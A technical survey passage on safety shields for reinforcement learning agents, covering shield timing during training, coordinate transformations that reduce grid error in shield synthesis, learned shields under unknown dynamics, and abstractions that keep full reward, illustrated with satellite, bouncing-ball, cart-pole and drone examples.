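Brorholt and colleagues also compared agents shielded from the start of training with agents shielded only afterwards. They trained each agent ten times and evaluated it on 1,000 runs each time. Agents trained with the shield generally did better. The next table shows the cruise-control results, where a lower cost is better.

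| When the shield acts | How it replaces an unsafe action | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| only after training | random allowed action | 11,371 |
| only after training | fewest later interventions | 11,791 |
| only after training | lowest cost | 10,768 |
| only after training | agent's favourite allowed action | 11,493 |
| from the start | not needed | 6,912 |

Choosing replacement actions more carefully saved at most 5%, while training with the shield saved 39%. Using the allowed action the agent ranked highest, which should change its behaviour least, was no better than choosing at random. An agent that trains without a shield may build its strategy around unsafe actions. When the shield later blocks them, the rest of the strategy no longer suits the actions that remain.

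### Coordinates that fit the motion

A grid error can grow with every step, because the opponent in the safety game may choose any point in the current cell and, after the ball moves, any point in the next cell. The opponent can make the ball lose energy in mid-air by always picking the slowest and lowest point, although the ball never loses energy there in the original model. The grid must be very fine to keep this false loss small.

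*Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* gives an extreme example of this problem. An object circles a round obstacle at a constant distance and can never hit it. On a square grid, however, some cells contain both points from which the object stays clear and points from which it enters a cell touching the obstacle. The algorithm removes those cells, then the cells that lead to them, until no cells are left.

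The solution is to describe each position by its angle and distance from the centre. An object's distance never changes, so an object in a ring of cells outside the obstacle stays in that ring. The obstacle's edge is also a straight line in these coordinates, and the algorithm removes nothing more after the first step.

For the bouncing ball, the useful quantity is mechanical energy per kilogram,

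E = 9.81 · height + ½ · velocity².

The ball's energy stays constant in free flight, so a grid of energy and velocity removes the false loss in mid-air. Velocity is still needed because energy alone does not determine whether the ball is above 4 metres. A grid of energy and height would not work, because these do not determine whether the ball is rising or falling, and the algorithm then marks every cell unsafe.

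The third example is a cart that must keep a pole upright. The designers had no constant quantity to use, so they looked ahead only three steps on a coarse grid to find the rough boundaries where the shield would start forcing the cart left or right. They fitted a curve between these two boundaries and measured the pole's angular velocity relative to it. The boundaries then ran almost parallel to the grid lines.

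| System | New coordinates | Cells before | Cells after | Time before | Time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite avoiding obstacles | angle and distance | 176,400 | 27,300 | 161 s | 10 s |
| Bouncing ball | energy and velocity | 520,000 | 650 | 19 min | 1.3 s |
| Cart and pole | angle and offset from the curve | 900 | 400 | 0.5 s | 0.2 s |

The time saving for the ball is probably overstated, because the 19 minutes match the 2023 figure for a grid of 3.6 million cells, not 520,000. *Uppaal Coshy* allows a fairer comparison within one tool, in which the same change of coordinates reduced the time from 218 to 5 seconds.

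A shield computed in the new coordinates is also safe in the old ones if the game includes every transition. At runtime, the system only has to convert the current state and look up its cell. If several real states have the same new coordinates, the shield must treat them alike, which can make it stricter.

The satellite results suggest that a poorly fitting grid also lowers reward. The satellite had to visit targets without hitting obstacles. Its agent scored 1.12 without a shield, 0.79 with a shield on the ordinary grid and 1.50 with a shield in the new coordinates. On the ordinary grid, the algorithm had marked a wide area around the central obstacle unsafe, although flying straight ahead was harmless there. The gain for the ball was small, at 36.6 hits instead of 37.6. The study gives a single figure for each setting. Each shield allowed some actions that the other blocked, so the ordinary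 shield wasn't just a stricter version of the new one.

### When the dynamics are unknown

The methods above need a simulator or equations of motion. Without either, the designer has to learn from data how the system moves, and the learning error combines with the grid error.

In the line example, suppose the data show only that "advance" moves the robot by between 0.08 and 0.12. A shield without a grid would then allow advancing below 0.88. With cells of width 0.1, the shield allows advancing only below 0.8, because the robot might leave the safe area from the cell between 0.8 and 0.9. The learning error alone shrinks the region where the shield allows advancing by 0.02, and the grid alone doesn't shrink it, but together they shrink it by 0.1.

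In *Learning-Based Shielding for Safe Autonomy under Unknown Dynamics*, Reed and Lahijanian combine both errors in an interval MDP. They fit a statistical model that predicts the next state, with a bound on its error. For each cell and action, they calculate where the system could land from any point in the cell, and enlarge that region to allow for the learning error and random disturbances. This gives a lowest and a highest probability of reaching each of the other cells. The disturbances must have a known maximum size, because unlimited ones would eventually push the system out of any bounded area.

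Reed and Lahijanian's algorithm starts with every action allowed. It repeatedly calculates the worst risk that each remaining action can lead to and deletes the actions whose risk reaches the limit p. They call the result the maximal set of safe policies, but the algorithm can delete more actions than necessary. Suppose a robot can travel between two rooms or stop safely in either, each trip has a crash probability of 0.1, and p = 0.15. Two trips have a total risk of 0.19, so the algorithm deletes the trips in both directions at once, although deleting one direction would be enough.

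They tested the method with p = 0.05. On a two-dimensional system, building the model took about 16 minutes, and none of a million simulated runs failed. The harder test used an Earth-observing satellite with 35 actions, which had to keep its battery charged and its reaction wheels from spinning too fast. The safety model used six measurements and 51,450 cells, only about six per dimension on average. Building it took 17 hours and 125,000 samples of each action.

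The guarantee for the satellite covered only the next two minutes, and in 20.4% of the cells no action could meet it. When Reed and Lahijanian required safety at all times, the algorithm found no safe action anywhere. They suspect that the measurements left out too much, such as the direction the wheels were spinning. But adding measurements would require many more cells.

The two-minute shield worked much better in simulation than its guarantee implied. Within ten orbits, all 1,000 satellites that acted at random failed without the shield, and none failed with it. The proven region is therefore small more because the model is limited than because the task is dangerous.

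Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, handle the grid error differently. They assume that the transition probabilities are weighted sums of known functions of the state and action, and estimate the weights from data. They calculate a conservative estimate of the probability of staying safe at each grid point, then subtract a margin to cover the states between points. For example, if the probability can change by at most 2 per unit of distance, a state 0.01 away from a grid point needs a margin of 0.02.

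The result is a set of states from which the agent can stay inside the set for N steps with probability at least 1 − ε. The proof requires separate data for each of the N steps and a set fixed in advance, but the algorithm uses the same data to search for the set and to update it during learning. Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee does not automatically cover this, so they present the running shield as a practical method motivated by the theory. The shield also needs an initial safe set.

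### When a simplified model costs no reward

A designer can also simplify a model by leaving out details, so that real states differing only in those details become a single state in the model. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues prove conditions under which a risk-budget shield built on such an abstraction loses no reward.

Their definition of an abstraction requires all states in a group to have the same safety status and the same available actions, and each action to have the same possible probabilities of leading to every other group. The cells of the bouncing-ball grid do not meet this definition, because two points in one cell can lead to different cells. The theorem therefore has little bearing on coarse grids.

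For abstractions that qualify, the shield always keeps the total risk within p. Losing no reward also requires conditional determinism, which means that the sequence of groups and actions so far determines exactly which real states the agent has visited. If this holds and the shield uses the exact value of the smallest achievable worst-case risk, it allows every policy that is safe under all the probabilities in the model.

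Leaving the dots out of PAC-MAN satisfies the condition. The dots start in fixed places and disappear when the player reaches them, so the player's past positions determine which ones remain.

In another example, a drone receives a parcel before each flight, and each parcel is urgent with probability 0.5. The drone can take a risk-free detour or a shortcut with a crash probability of 0.2, and the limit on the total risk is p = 0.1. Taking the shortcut with an urgent parcel earns 10, and everything else earns nothing. The best policy takes the shortcut only with urgent parcels. Its total risk is 0.5 · 0.2 = 0.1, so it is safe, and it earns 5 on average.

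A parcel's urgency does not affect how dangerous either route is, so the designer leaves it out of the safety model. The sequence of groups then no longer shows whether the parcel is urgent, so the condition fails. The shield has to give both kinds of parcel the same budget of 0.1. With an urgent parcel, the drone may take the shortcut only half the time, and its average reward falls to 2.5.

No other shield based on this safety model could safely allow the best policy, because the model would be the same if every parcel were urgent, and the policy would then crash on 20% of flights. Certifying the policy requires knowing how often urgent parcels arrive.

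If the designer adds urgency and its probability to the model, the drone can assign a budget of 0.2 to urgent parcels and 0 to ordinary ones. This restores the full reward but doubles the number of states in which the drone chooses a route. With p = 0, the designer could have left urgency out without reducing the reward, because there would have been no risk to divide between the parcels.
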